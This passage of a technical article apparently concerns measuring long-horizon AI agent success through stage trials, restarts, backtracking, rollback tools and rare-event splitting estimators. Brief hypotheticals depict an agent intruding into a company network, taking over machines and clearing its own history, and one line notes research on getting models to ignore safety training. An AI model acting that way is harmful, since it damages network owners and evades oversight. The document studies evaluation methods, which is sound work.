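| A quarter of start states are hopeless | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half of start states are hopeless | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The start state decides the cost completely | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the missing address explains all the attempts that never finish, restarts no longer improve the chance of success within 10 million tokens, but they still help the agent finish sooner. With a budget of 3 million tokens, three short attempts succeed 47% of the time, compared with 30% for one longer attempt. In the last row, restarts do harm because if a start state requires 10 million tokens, every attempt from it does too.

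An evaluator who runs one trial per start state can't tell these cases apart. Running several trials from each state would distinguish them, because results from the same state would be more alike than expected by chance.

The proof that one cutoff is best also fails when attempts share a cause, because each failure is then evidence about how later attempts will go. In the third case, one failed short attempt raises the chance that the start state is hopeless from 50% to 71%, and three raise it to 94%. In *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs*, Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz (2002) found the best policy for dependent attempts using dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. In their *Hardness-Aware Restart Policies*, the policy revises its estimate of how hard the problem is while the program is solving it.

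When coding agents attempt the same task repeatedly, shared causes of success or failure seem to be very common. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software bugs. It succeeded in 68% of runs, fixing 77 bugs all eight times and 28 bugs not once. If each run had independently had a 68% chance of success, the agent would have fixed about seven bugs all eight times and failed all eight times on practically none.

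*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. The outcomes of two runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82. A correlation of 0.8 means that, after one failure, a fresh attempt at the same task succeeds only a fifth as often as the average attempt. Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are harder than others. An average success rate over many tasks is therefore a very poor guide to how well a restart would do on one of them.

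### Knowing when to restart

Shen and colleagues state that, under a run budget of B tokens, an agent that has used t tokens should restart if a fresh run with the remaining B − t is more likely to succeed than the current one. Minimizing average token use is not quite the right goal here, because tokens left over after a failure are of no use.

Researchers rebuilt intermediate states of 47 failed runs and let the agent continue from each state many times to measure its chance of success from there. They then calculated the effect of restarting each run at the first step where a fresh run's chance of success was at least ten percentage points higher. On the affected tasks, the expected success rate rose from 44% to 57%. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected rate by seven points.

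The 57% figure is based on the assumption that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. As a partial check, the researchers ran 240 real restarts from the chosen points. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but well above the 26% expected from continuing. An agent could not use this method in a full run, because it took an average of 331 extra runs to track how the chance of success changed over a single failed run.

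Signals that take little compute have done much worse. Srinivasan and colleagues trained several monitors to predict from the first 20,000 tokens of a run whether it would succeed. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the monitors picked the successful one about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then used recorded runs to work out what would have happened if an agent had restarted whenever the predicted chance of success was below the median, with a total of 75,000 tokens for both attempts. Continuing solved between 4.6 and 8.1 percentage points more tasks than restarting in all four datasets. Across all limits and thresholds, continuing had a higher success rate at a lower cost in 216 of 224 settings.

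The distribution of run lengths probably explains much of this. In the largest dataset, 93% of runs were still going at 30,000 tokens and 23% at 60,000. Restarting at 20,000 therefore abandoned nearly every run before it could finish, and often left too few tokens for the next one. This is strong evidence against restarting early on a tight budget, but weaker evidence about runs with budgets of many millions of tokens.

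Keeping some of the abandoned work may be better than a clean restart. Srinivasan and colleagues report an experiment from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which an agent fixed 66.6% of bugs without restarts, 66.8% with clean restarts, and 71.8% when the new attempt inherited the old one's code edits. Such an attempt falls between a restart and a retry, so a stage trial that allows only clean restarts would miss the gain.

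### One long run or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues tested restarts on a wider range of tasks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They compared one run that had the whole token budget with two, five or ten runs that split it equally, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The table shows success rates in per cent at the full budget, and the total budget at which ten short runs began to do better than one long one.

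| Benchmark | Full budget (tokens) | One run | Ten runs | Gain (points) | Ten runs better from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 10M | 50.1 | 78.4 | 28.3 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7 | 60.6 | 18.9 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7 | 72.0 | 6.3 | 5–10M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5 | 65.3 | 2.8 | 9–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3 | 70.1 | 2.8 | 23–30M |

The two benchmarks with large gains consist of questions that the model answers without tools. A new attempt has nothing to rebuild, and a long run that has settled on a wrong answer tends to repeat it. In the other three benchmarks, the agent works in an environment whose state changes, and each attempt needs a lot of work before it can succeed, so splitting the budget too early leaves every attempt unfinished.

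The HealthBench gain is probably inflated. A language model marked the answers, and when the researchers compared its scores with those of two stronger models, they found 17% were too high by more than 0.2 and about as many were too low. They argue that these errors cancel out. That would be true of an average, but in a best-of-ten score, one answer marked too high is enough to count the task as solved. The same check on Humanity's Last Exam found almost no wrong answers marked as correct, so that gain is more reliable.

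On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest models tested (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. FrontierMath is so small that a single task could account for a loss, but Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench, which is much larger. Starting again helps a model less, and can set it back more, if it can notice its own mistakes and recover from them.

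### Restarts in a stage trial

A stage trial with one long attempt can badly understate the success rate of an agent that restarts in full runs. Suppose a task has four stages like the one in the first example, with independent attempts and a run budget of 40 million tokens. An agent that restarts after every 1 million tokens can make 40 attempts and needs four successes, which it gets 99.9% of the time. If the evaluator gives each stage a single attempt of 10 million tokens, the pass rate is 50% per stage and the chained estimate is 6%.

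Some evaluators count a stage as passed if any of k trials passes. This best-of-k score describes a full run only if the agent could make those k attempts itself, which requires a large enough token budget. Ten trials of 10 million tokens each use 100 million, so a best-of-ten score at that length can't represent a stage in a run with a budget of 40 million.

As with retries, the agent would also need to be able to reset its environment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes how this works for coding tasks: software stops the old process, returns the workspace to its original snapshot and gives the new attempt an empty history, along with notes on earlier failures. An agent inside somebody else's network could clear its own history, but a defender would still remember the alarms set off by its first attempt. If such an agent gets only one try at each stage in the example, it succeeds in at most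 6% of full runs, while chaining best-of-ten scores from short trials gives an estimate of 89%.

Finally, the agent would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded. In a best-of-k score, the grader does this. Suppose that every short attempt in the example ends with an answer that looks finished, and that 30% of the answers are right. An agent that can't tell them apart gains nothing from making ten attempts, because whichever answer it picks has a 30% chance of being right. Over four stages, its success rate is 0.8%, compared with the 89% from the best-of-ten scores. Many agents would fall between these figures. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that, on some benchmarks, a language model can choose among finished answers well enough to recover much of what is lost without a grader.

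## Returning to an earlier stage

Retries and restarts keep the agent within its current stage. Sometimes the problem comes from an earlier stage, and the agent has to backtrack, which means redoing or changing a stage it had already passed.

An agent may need to backtrack because the milestone check missed a mistake. Suppose an agent moves a company's sales records into a new database, and the check only counts the records. The count is right, so the agent passes, but it has swapped the day and the month in some of the dates. Two stages later the monthly totals look wrong, and the agent has to go back and convert the dates again.

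An agent may also have to backtrack when it has made no mistake. Suppose an agent attacking a network can pass a milestone by taking control of any machine inside it. The agent takes over the first one it finds, and later discovers that a firewall it can't get past separates that machine from the target server. Its best option is to go back and take over a different machine.

A stage trial that starts from a correct state supplied by the evaluator gives misleading results in both situations. The dates in the supplied database are right, so the evaluator never learns whether the agent would have noticed and repaired the swapped ones, and the chained estimate is too high. In the network example, an expert who could get past the firewall may have written the reference solution, and the trial then starts on the machine where this agent gets stuck. If the evaluator has switched off the other machines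 or told the agent to work on this stage alone, the agent fails where it could have escaped in a full run, and the estimate is too low.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case of inherited error. An agent's first change to a Python project failed hidden tests. The same agent then made the next change twice, once on top of the developers' code and once on top of its own. It passed with the developers' code, but with its own code it extended the earlier defect instead of repairing it, and failed. A good starting point can also matter more than a difference between models. On one of the projects that Deng and colleagues studied, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on separate milestones than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did in continuous runs.

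### Returns as a Markov chain

A small Markov chain model shows how much returning to an earlier stage can add to the success rate. A Markov chain describes a process that moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the current state.

In a two-stage task, the agent is at any time either working on stage 1, working on stage 2, finished or failed. The table gives the chance of each move between these states.

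| From | To stage 1 | To stage 2 | To finished | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | – | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Stage 2 | 0.3 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Counting only direct passes gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, but this treats the 30% of visits to stage 2 that end in a return to stage 1 as failures. To succeed after one return, the agent has to pass stage 1, return from stage 2, pass stage 1 again and then pass stage 2, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.115. Allowing one return therefore raises the success rate to about 0.595.

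Each further return multiplies the probability by another 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. With at most k returns, the success rate is

0.48 × (1 + 0.24 + 0.24² + ... + 0.24^k)

There is a quicker way to find the rate for unlimited returns. Call it s. An agent that goes back to stage 1 is in the same position as at the start, so its chance of success is again s, and

s = 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.3 × s)

This gives s = 0.48/0.76, or 0.632. The simple product is about a quarter too low, and the shortfall grows with the length of the task. Five such pairs of stages in a row would succeed 10% of the time, but the simple product would be 2.5%.

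The run budget limits how many times the agent can return to an earlier stage. Suppose each pass through stage 1 uses 3 million tokens and each pass through stage 2 uses 1 million, whatever the outcome.

| Run budget | Returns the agent can afford | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0 | 0.480 |
| 8M | 1 | 0.595 |
| 12M | 2 | 0.623 |
| 16M | 3 | 0.629 |
| No limit | Any number | 0.632 |

A budget of 7 million is no better than one of 4 million, because an agent that redid stage 1 would have nothing left for stage 2. Most of the benefit here comes from the first return, so an evaluator who ignores later returns would be only slightly wrong.

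The model assumes that the agent's chances are the same after a return as before, but as with retries, they may be better or worse. Going back may also take little work, as when the agent converts a few dates without rebuilding the database. An evaluator could treat "stage 2, second visit" as a separate state with its own probabilities and resource use, but would need many runs to measure them.

### Stage success as first arrival

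It is simpler to count returns to an earlier stage as part of the trial and change the definition of success. The agent then succeeds at stage 2 if, after reaching milestone 1, it reaches milestone 2 for the first time by any path, including one that goes back through stage 1. Mathematicians call this first arrival a first passage.

In the example with unlimited returns, the chance of success at stage 2 under this definition, h, satisfies

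h = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 × h

so h is 0.789, and 0.8 × 0.789 is 0.632, the full-run rate. If the agent can afford only one return, the figure for stage 2 is 0.744, and the product is 0.595.

The chain rule is exact under this definition. A run reaches each milestone for the first time at most once, however often the agent goes back and forth. If no run can reach a milestone without having reached the one before it, the runs that reach each milestone are a subset of those that reached the previous one. The conditional probabilities then always multiply to the probability of reaching the last milestone. This is true even if the stages are not independent, the Markov assumption fails or the agent makes many repairs. The chain rule therefore no longer needs the requirement Lin and colleagues set for the ordinary formula, that no failed step is repaired later.

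The last milestone has to cover the completed task, including everything that should still hold at the end. Otherwise an agent that ruins stage 1 while finishing stage 2 would count as successful. Agents commonly break earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on the same software project. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a test that had previously passed.

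A trial that uses this definition must keep the earlier parts of the environment accessible. The agent needs write access to the files from earlier stages, the other machines must be running, and the instructions must describe the whole task. The start states must also include the flawed results that pass the milestone check in real runs, so a state that an expert has corrected is unsuitable.

The trial must also deduct the tokens used in going back from the agent's budget. In the example with a run budget of 8 million tokens, an agent that has passed stage 1 has 5 million left. That is enough for one try at stage 2, one return to stage 1 and one more try at stage 2. If the evaluator restored a good stage 1 result without deducting any tokens whenever the agent went back, 5 million would be enough for five tries at stage 2, and the chained estimate would be 0.68 instead of 0.595.

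In these trials, an agent that starts at stage 5 may go all the way back to stage 1, so in the worst case testing one stage takes as long as a full run.

### How often agents go back unaided

This would matter little if agents rarely returned to earlier stages. An experiment by Cuadron and Gupta gives an idea of how much later repairs contribute. They built 280 chains of requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, using the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agent never saw the results and was not told that it was working on a chain.

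When agents started from the developers' code, they completed about 95% of requests, which gives a chained estimate of 36% for 20 requests (0.95^20). In the actual chains, 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking an earlier test, which is close to the estimate. But 51% ended with every test passing, because in another 12% of attempts the agent missed a request or broke an earlier test and fixed the problem by the end. These attempts made up nearly a quarter of the completed chains, and multiplying separate success rates leaves them out.

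Most errors stayed in the code because agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Each uncorrected failure also made the next request harder. Averaged over the ten models, agents completed 93% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 88% when one was, 82% with two and 74% with three or more. Some of this decline occurred because hard requests tend to follow one another, but agents also did worse on the same requests when they built on their own code than when they started from the developers' code.

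In the same comparison, when the agent's own earlier work had passed all the hidden tests, its success rate on the next request was on average one percentage point lower than when it started from the developers' code. Starting from human-written code therefore changes the results little if the milestone checks are thorough. It changes them a lot if the checks are weak, because many of the agent's own "passed" states then contain faults that the human-written code does not.

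Agents that operate desktop software seem even worse at backtracking. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 619 failed runs by six agents and located the decision that caused each failure. They restored the computer and the recorded history to a point between 0 and 25 steps after that decision and let the same agent continue, without telling it that anything was wrong. With the best combination of agent and starting point, the agent completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three tries. At every starting point, each agent explicitly recognised a problem in at most 44% of runs.

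The first clear sign of these errors came a median of 17 steps after the bad decision, and in 60% of the runs with a clear sign, it came only at the last step. Noticing the error did not help much. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent noticed the error and 12.2% in runs where it did not. Often the agent identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged.

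Both figures are low partly because every case came from a run that had failed. Duan and colleagues found that agents on similar tasks recovered from about half of all their errors. Errors that agents repair quickly rarely cause a failure, so they are missing from the sample. The low rates describe how agents deal with errors they have already overlooked once, which is when backtracking is most needed.

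Agents may be able to return to an earlier state more often than they do. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs on desktop tasks, steered the agent off course partway through, and tested whether it could restore the earlier state. They counted a recovery as successful if the screen matched that of the earlier state and the remaining recorded actions then completed the task. Agents that carried on with the task seldom restored the earlier state. When the researchers told them to restore it and described it, their success rate rose more than tenfold. Telling the agent in a stage trial that its starting point may contain errors could therefore inflate the estimate, much as passing on the grader's verdict does.

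Telling an agent that it failed has a smaller but still considerable effect. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed and allowed one round of repair, which raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation on the same code without the message did not help.

Some benchmarks can't measure backtracking because they end the run at the first failure. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rounds of coding work that started from reference solutions with rounds in one continuous project. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% on the separate rounds and 44.0% on the continuous project, where the score took the best of four attempts. A project that failed one round got no credit for any later round, so the agent couldn't go back. The gap shows how hard it is to keep a project correct from round to round, but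 it doesn't measure the error of a chained estimate.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

The date example suggests that a run can go wrong long before it fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a three-state Markov chain. A clean run contains no uncorrected error, a contaminated run contains one but could still succeed, and a failed run cannot be repaired.

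At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

Wang and colleagues set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05, which are illustrative values, not measurements, and varied r, the agent's chance of recovering at each step. If the agent never recovers, a run has an 11% chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, this rises to 64%. Halving the rate of new errors without any recovery would raise it only to 31%, and a 5% chance of recovery per step would have the same effect. They conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, which they describe as driven by detection, since an agent has to find an error before it can repair it.

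In the model, an evaluator can also split the 100 steps into four trials of 25 and start each one clean. The result then depends on whether the milestone check is weak and passes any run that hasn't failed, or strict and passes only clean runs.

| | No recovery | 25% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full run has not failed | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Chained estimate with weak checks | 0.32 | 0.67 |
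| Full run ends clean | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Chained estimate with strict checks | 0.05 | 0.45 |

With weak checks and no recovery, the estimate is almost three times too high, because each trial starts without the errors that the agent left in the previous one. If the agent recovers quickly, clean starts make little difference, since most errors would have been gone within a few steps anyway. Strict checks give the right estimate when there is no recovery, but too low an estimate when there is, because they count a run as lost if it is contaminated at a milestone, even though the agent may be about to repair it. Cuadron and Gupta's results have the same pattern, with 39% of attempts free of errors throughout and 51% correct at the end.

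How large r is for real agents remains unclear. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to record where the error in each run began and what happened to it. In 72% of the runs, evidence such as a web page or a message from another agent contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. A problem was flagged in 31% of all the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back.

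This doesn't show that r is close to zero, because runs in which an agent removed the error were more likely to succeed and therefore to be left out of the sample. It does suggest that an agent can know something is wrong and still not go back far enough to correct it, as Hu and colleagues also found on desktop tasks.

### What a rollback tool adds

An agent without a rollback tool has to undo its work by hand, for example by rewriting a file it damaged. A rollback tool saves copies of the environment during the run and can restore one of them. Three research groups tested such tools in 2026.

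*AgentRewind* lets an agent choose an earlier point in its run. The software restores the files and the agent's history to that point and adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements, the agent using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only continue from where it was and 87.8% when it could rewind. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it completed 78.7% by continuing, 70.8% by starting the whole task again with notes from earlier attempts, and 83.1% by rewinding.

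One task shows why going back part of the way can be better than continuing or starting again. The task was to repair a library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files without altering them, including some that were deliberately damaged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. When it could only continue, it created replacements with similar damage, but they were not identical to the originals. Starting again restored the original files but undid the library repairs, and all 26 new attempts failed. With the tool, the model went back to the point just before cataloguing, kept the repairs and finished the task.

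The 26-point gain on the engineering tasks is probably larger than the gain in a typical full run would be. Many of these tasks involve operations that ordinary software can't undo, which is where a rollback tool is most useful, although every task can be solved without one. After each submission, the agent also learned which requirement it had failed to meet, so it did not have to detect the error alone. Runs had no limit on steps, time or tokens, and stopped early only after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 4 points.

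Telling a stuck agent to try a different approach is rarely enough for it to recover. The researchers took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure, gave the agent this instruction, and continued each run both with and without the tool. The agent completed the task in 8% of cases without the tool and 30% with it.

Restoring only part of the earlier state can do harm. When the tool restored the agent's history but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that never rewinds. After a partial restore, the agent remembers the files as they were before they changed. An evaluator who saves start states for stage trials could create the same mismatch by pairing a history with files from a different moment.

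Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested Rollback-Induced Reflection. A reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, checks the run from time to time and decides whether to go back and how far. The agent keeps a record of what it learned on the abandoned path. The researchers tested three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and GAIA's questions for AI assistants, giving every method the same interaction budget. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the method beat the best of five alternatives by 3.1, 6.6 and 3.0 points for the three models.

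The agent did best with both the restored environment and the record. On the science experiments with the model DeepSeek-V3, it succeeded in 76.8% of tasks with both, 70.5% with the record alone and 69.4% with the restored environment alone. It went back about once per task. An older rollback method went back about three times per task and, with the same model, averaged 47.7% over the three benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for an agent with no recovery method. Going back uses up steps, so an agent that goes back too often can run out of them.

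Rollback-Induced Reflection lost only once, by two points on GAIA with the strongest model. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which left few steps for a second path. The budgets may also have been unequal in tokens, because the reviewer and its helpers made almost ten extra requests per task on the science experiments, and the researchers counted these separately from the agent's steps.

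An agent may also need training before it can use such a tool well. In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a method called ReTRAIL to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to go back and to summarise what it had learned. They compared it with versions of the same model trained in ordinary ways, including one trained with GRPO. All runs had a budget of 60 requests to the model, including requests for summaries. The table gives success rates in per cent.

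| Benchmark | ReTRAIL, no rewind | ReTRAIL, with rewind | GRPO, no rewind | GRPO, with rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 58.8 | 63.5 | 54.6 | 51.6 |
| Sokoban | 76.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| ALFWorld | 92.7 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7 | 62.0 | 48.9 | 47.5 |

The tool helped the model that had practised with it and slightly hurt the one that had not. The largest gain was on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. Without the tool, a player can't undo pushing a box into the wrong corner.

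Ye and colleagues also report a rate of 95.3% on MineSweeper, where the player must avoid hidden mines. The agent had up to three attempts, so it could go back after stepping on a mine. All three attempts shared the 60 requests, which made the budget realistic, but if failures had been irreversible, the task would have ended at the first mine.

A stage trial should include a rollback tool only if the agent will have the same tool in the full run, and should count its use against the budget in the same way. Restoring a snapshot of the whole test environment is not a substitute for the tool, because it also undoes network requests and changes to outside services, which *AgentRewind* can't reverse.

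One of the 82 engineering tasks shows how returning to an earlier stage could inflate an estimated success rate. The agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and recover other programmers' lost work. That work survives only in old versions that no longer belong to any branch, and removing the passwords means deleting old versions, so an agent that removes the passwords first permanently destroys the work. If an evaluator let the agent return to a snapshot and do the two jobs in the other order, the trial would count as a success, even though in a project with no backup the run would already have failed.

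## Two methods that make the chained estimate match a full run

With separate stage limits, an evaluator has to guess how a full run would divide its budget. Two methods avoid this guess. In the first, each stage trial receives whatever budget an earlier trial left unused. In the second, the evaluator measures how much budget each stage uses and calculates how often the total stays within the full run's budget, B.

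A small example shows how both methods work. A task has two stages and a run budget of 4 million tokens. Each stage independently uses 1 million tokens with probability 0.2, uses 3 million with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. A full run succeeds if both stages use 1 million (probability 0.04) or if one uses 1 million and the other 3 million (0.12), so the true success rate is 0.16. The chained estimate would be 0.04 with a limit of 2 million tokens per stage, and 0.25 with a limit of 4 million per stage.

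### Carrying the unspent budget forward

The first method has five steps.

1. Start N agents at the real beginning of the task, each with the whole run budget B.
2. Stop each agent when it reaches the first milestone or runs out of budget. If it reached the milestone, save the environment, the files, the history and the amount it has spent.
3. Record the fraction of the N trials that reached the milestone.
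4. Draw N start states at random from the saved ones, using some more than once if necessary, and let an agent continue from each with B minus the amount already spent.
5. Do the same at every later milestone, and multiply the fractions.

In the example, 100 agents begin stage 1. About 20 pass it with 3 million tokens left and 30 pass it with 1 million left, so the first fraction is 0.5. The evaluator then draws 100 start states from these 50. About 40 of them have 3 million tokens left, which is enough to pass stage 2 half the time. The other 60 have 1 million left, which is enough to pass one time in five. In total 20 + 12 = 32 trials pass, so the second fraction is 0.32 and the chained estimate is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16.

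The 0.32 applies to stage 2 only in a run with this budget. If B were 6 million, every agent would enter stage 2 with at least 3 million tokens, and the figure would be 0.5.

Statisticians call this procedure multilevel splitting. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on nuclear shielding. Very few particles get through a thick shield, so the simulation copies those that get partway and follows the copies. *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) lists later uses, such as estimating how often two aircraft come too close to each other. For an agent, milestones in the task take the place of depths in the shield.

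Most of this research is about whether a process reaches its target before it returns to its starting point. A run budget sets a deadline instead. Clémençon, Cousien and colleagues (2013), in *On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis*, consider deadlines in epidemics, such as whether the number of infected people reaches a critical level by a given date. The existing theory also covers deadlines if each saved state includes the time elapsed. The algorithm that Hodgson and colleagues describe already stores each copy's position and the time it reached a level. For an agent, the saved state records tokens spent instead of time.

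The main alternative to splitting is importance sampling, which changes the process to make success more common and then corrects for the change. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, points out that splitting doesn't change the process. Splitting therefore suits an evaluator who can run an agent but can't adjust the probabilities of what it writes.

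### When the estimate is unbiased

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the true success rate. To see why this holds here, we can score each start state by the probability that an agent continuing from it with the remaining budget would finish the task. The argument holds even though the evaluator doesn't know these scores.

The product of the fractions recorded so far and the average score of the new start states has the same expected value at every milestone. In the example, it is 0.16 at the beginning and 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.16 after stage 1. The expected value stays the same because a state's score is the average of the scores it can lead to, counting failure as zero, and drawing at random from the survivors doesn't change their average score in expectation. At the end of the task every survivor has a score of 1, so the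 product of the fractions is, on average, the true success rate.

This is true for any N, even a small one. The result is well established. An early proof had a gap, but according to Hodgson and colleagues, other researchers closed it in 2011.

The argument depends on several conditions. Every successful full run has to pass every milestone in order, where a milestone counts as passed when the agent first reaches it. Saved states have to include everything that affects the rest of the run. If a login session expires while a snapshot is in storage, the restored agent has a lower chance of success than the original had, and the estimate will be too low. If the agent can see its remaining budget in a full run, it has to see the same figure when tested stage by stage. Trials also have to end eventually, which *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) lists as a requirement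 of the method. The run budget ensures that they do.

Finally, the evaluator has to keep the results in which no agent reaches a milestone, and count them as zero. Suppose 10% of agents pass the first stage and the evaluator starts ten agents. All ten will fail in 35% of evaluations. An evaluator who started again each time this happened would report, on average, 1.5 times the true rate.

An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. Suppose that 20% of runs pass stage 1. One in 50 of the resulting states gives a 90% chance of finishing the task, and the others give a 2% chance, so the true success rate is 0.75%. With 100 initial runs, about two evaluations in three will include none of the good states, and their estimates will average 0.4%. The remaining third will average 1.5%. An evaluator who repeats the procedure two or three times may well get consistent answers that are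 all about half the true rate.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem, which researchers call apparent bias, in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*. In some of their experiments, the confidence intervals from different progress measures did not overlap until they had repeated the procedure enough times. They suggest comparing progress measures as a check. The estimate is unbiased whichever measure the evaluator uses, so a clear disagreement between two measures means that at least one of them needs more repetitions. For an agent, the evaluator could compare two sets of milestones.

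### Fixed copies or fixed trials

The procedure above, called fixed effort, runs N trials at every stage, however many agents passed the previous one. In the other common version, fixed splitting, the evaluator makes a set number of copies of every trial that reaches a milestone. With c1 copies after the first milestone, c2 after the second and so on, the estimate is the number of trials that finish the task divided by N × c1 × c2 × ... × cn-1. Both versions give unbiased estimates.

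Fixed splitting works well if the evaluator already knows roughly how hard the stages are. Suppose the evaluator starts 100 agents on a four-stage task and makes ten copies of each survivor.

| Success rate at each stage | Trials at stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |

If the stages are easier than expected, the amount of computation grows rapidly, and if they are harder, the trials die out. L'Ecuyer and colleagues find that fixed splitting is more efficient in theory with the ideal number of copies, but extremely sensitive to that number. They usually prefer fixed effort because nobody knows the ideal number in practice. An evaluator could also estimate the number from a small pilot and then run the main evaluation separately, as in one method that Hodgson and colleagues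 cite.

Fixed splitting needs less storage than fixed effort. The evaluator can follow one agent and its copies to the end before starting the next, so it never has to keep more than about one saved state per milestone. With fixed effort, the evaluator has to keep every state that reached a milestone until all the trials at that stage are over. Storage may then be a real constraint when each state is a snapshot of several computers.

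With fixed effort, the evaluator can use each saved state about equally often instead of drawing start states at random. With 50 saved states and 100 trials, each state gets two trials. L'Ecuyer and colleagues show that this reduces the variance, because it avoids using some states more than others by chance. The refinement needs no extra trials, but its effect is small in the two-stage example, where the standard error falls from 0.030 to 0.029.

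Much of the work in splitting goes into trials that fail, because each has to continue until it ends. Stopping trials that have fallen back several levels saves work, and L'Ecuyer and colleagues accept the small bias this causes when such trials would hardly ever recover. For agents, the bias could be large, because they sometimes recover by going back. In the earlier Markov chain example, stopping every agent that returned to stage 1 would have given a success rate of 0.48 instead of 0.632. The RESTART algorithm avoids the bias by stopping only the extra copies when they fall below the level at which it made them, while letting the original continue.

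### Splitting on language models

In 2024, Højmark and colleagues ran stage trials that were in effect fixed-effort splitting on agents, because each later trial started from a saved state and apparently could use only the messages that remained. They did not use that name, but they compared their method to subset simulation, a related technique from reliability engineering, and recommended that future work adapt other rare-event methods. No later study appears to have used splitting on tool-using agents with a run budget.

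Researchers have used related methods on language models that don't use tools. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *SCARCE* (2026) uses a series of nested events to estimate how often attackers can get a model to ignore its safety training.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and colleagues suggested, is the method closest to what an evaluator of agents would need. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply it to rare unsafe responses. They pause a set of partly written responses at fixed lengths and group them by how likely they seem to become unsafe. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total probability. They prove that the estimate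 is unbiased however the responses are grouped.

With agents, the evaluator could pause each run after every 500,000 tokens it uses, so that all paused runs have the same number of tokens left. Suppose 95 of 100 runs are in stage 1 at the first pause and five are in stage 2. The evaluator continues with 50 copies from each group. Each copy in stage 1 represents 1.9% of all runs (0.95/50), and each copy in stage 2 represents 0.1% (0.05/50). At the end, the evaluator adds up the shares of the runs that finished the task.

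A weighted ensemble would also count successful runs that don't pass the milestones in a fixed order, which ordinary splitting leaves out. A run that skips a milestone is just in a different group, and it still counts if it finishes. Badly chosen groups make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

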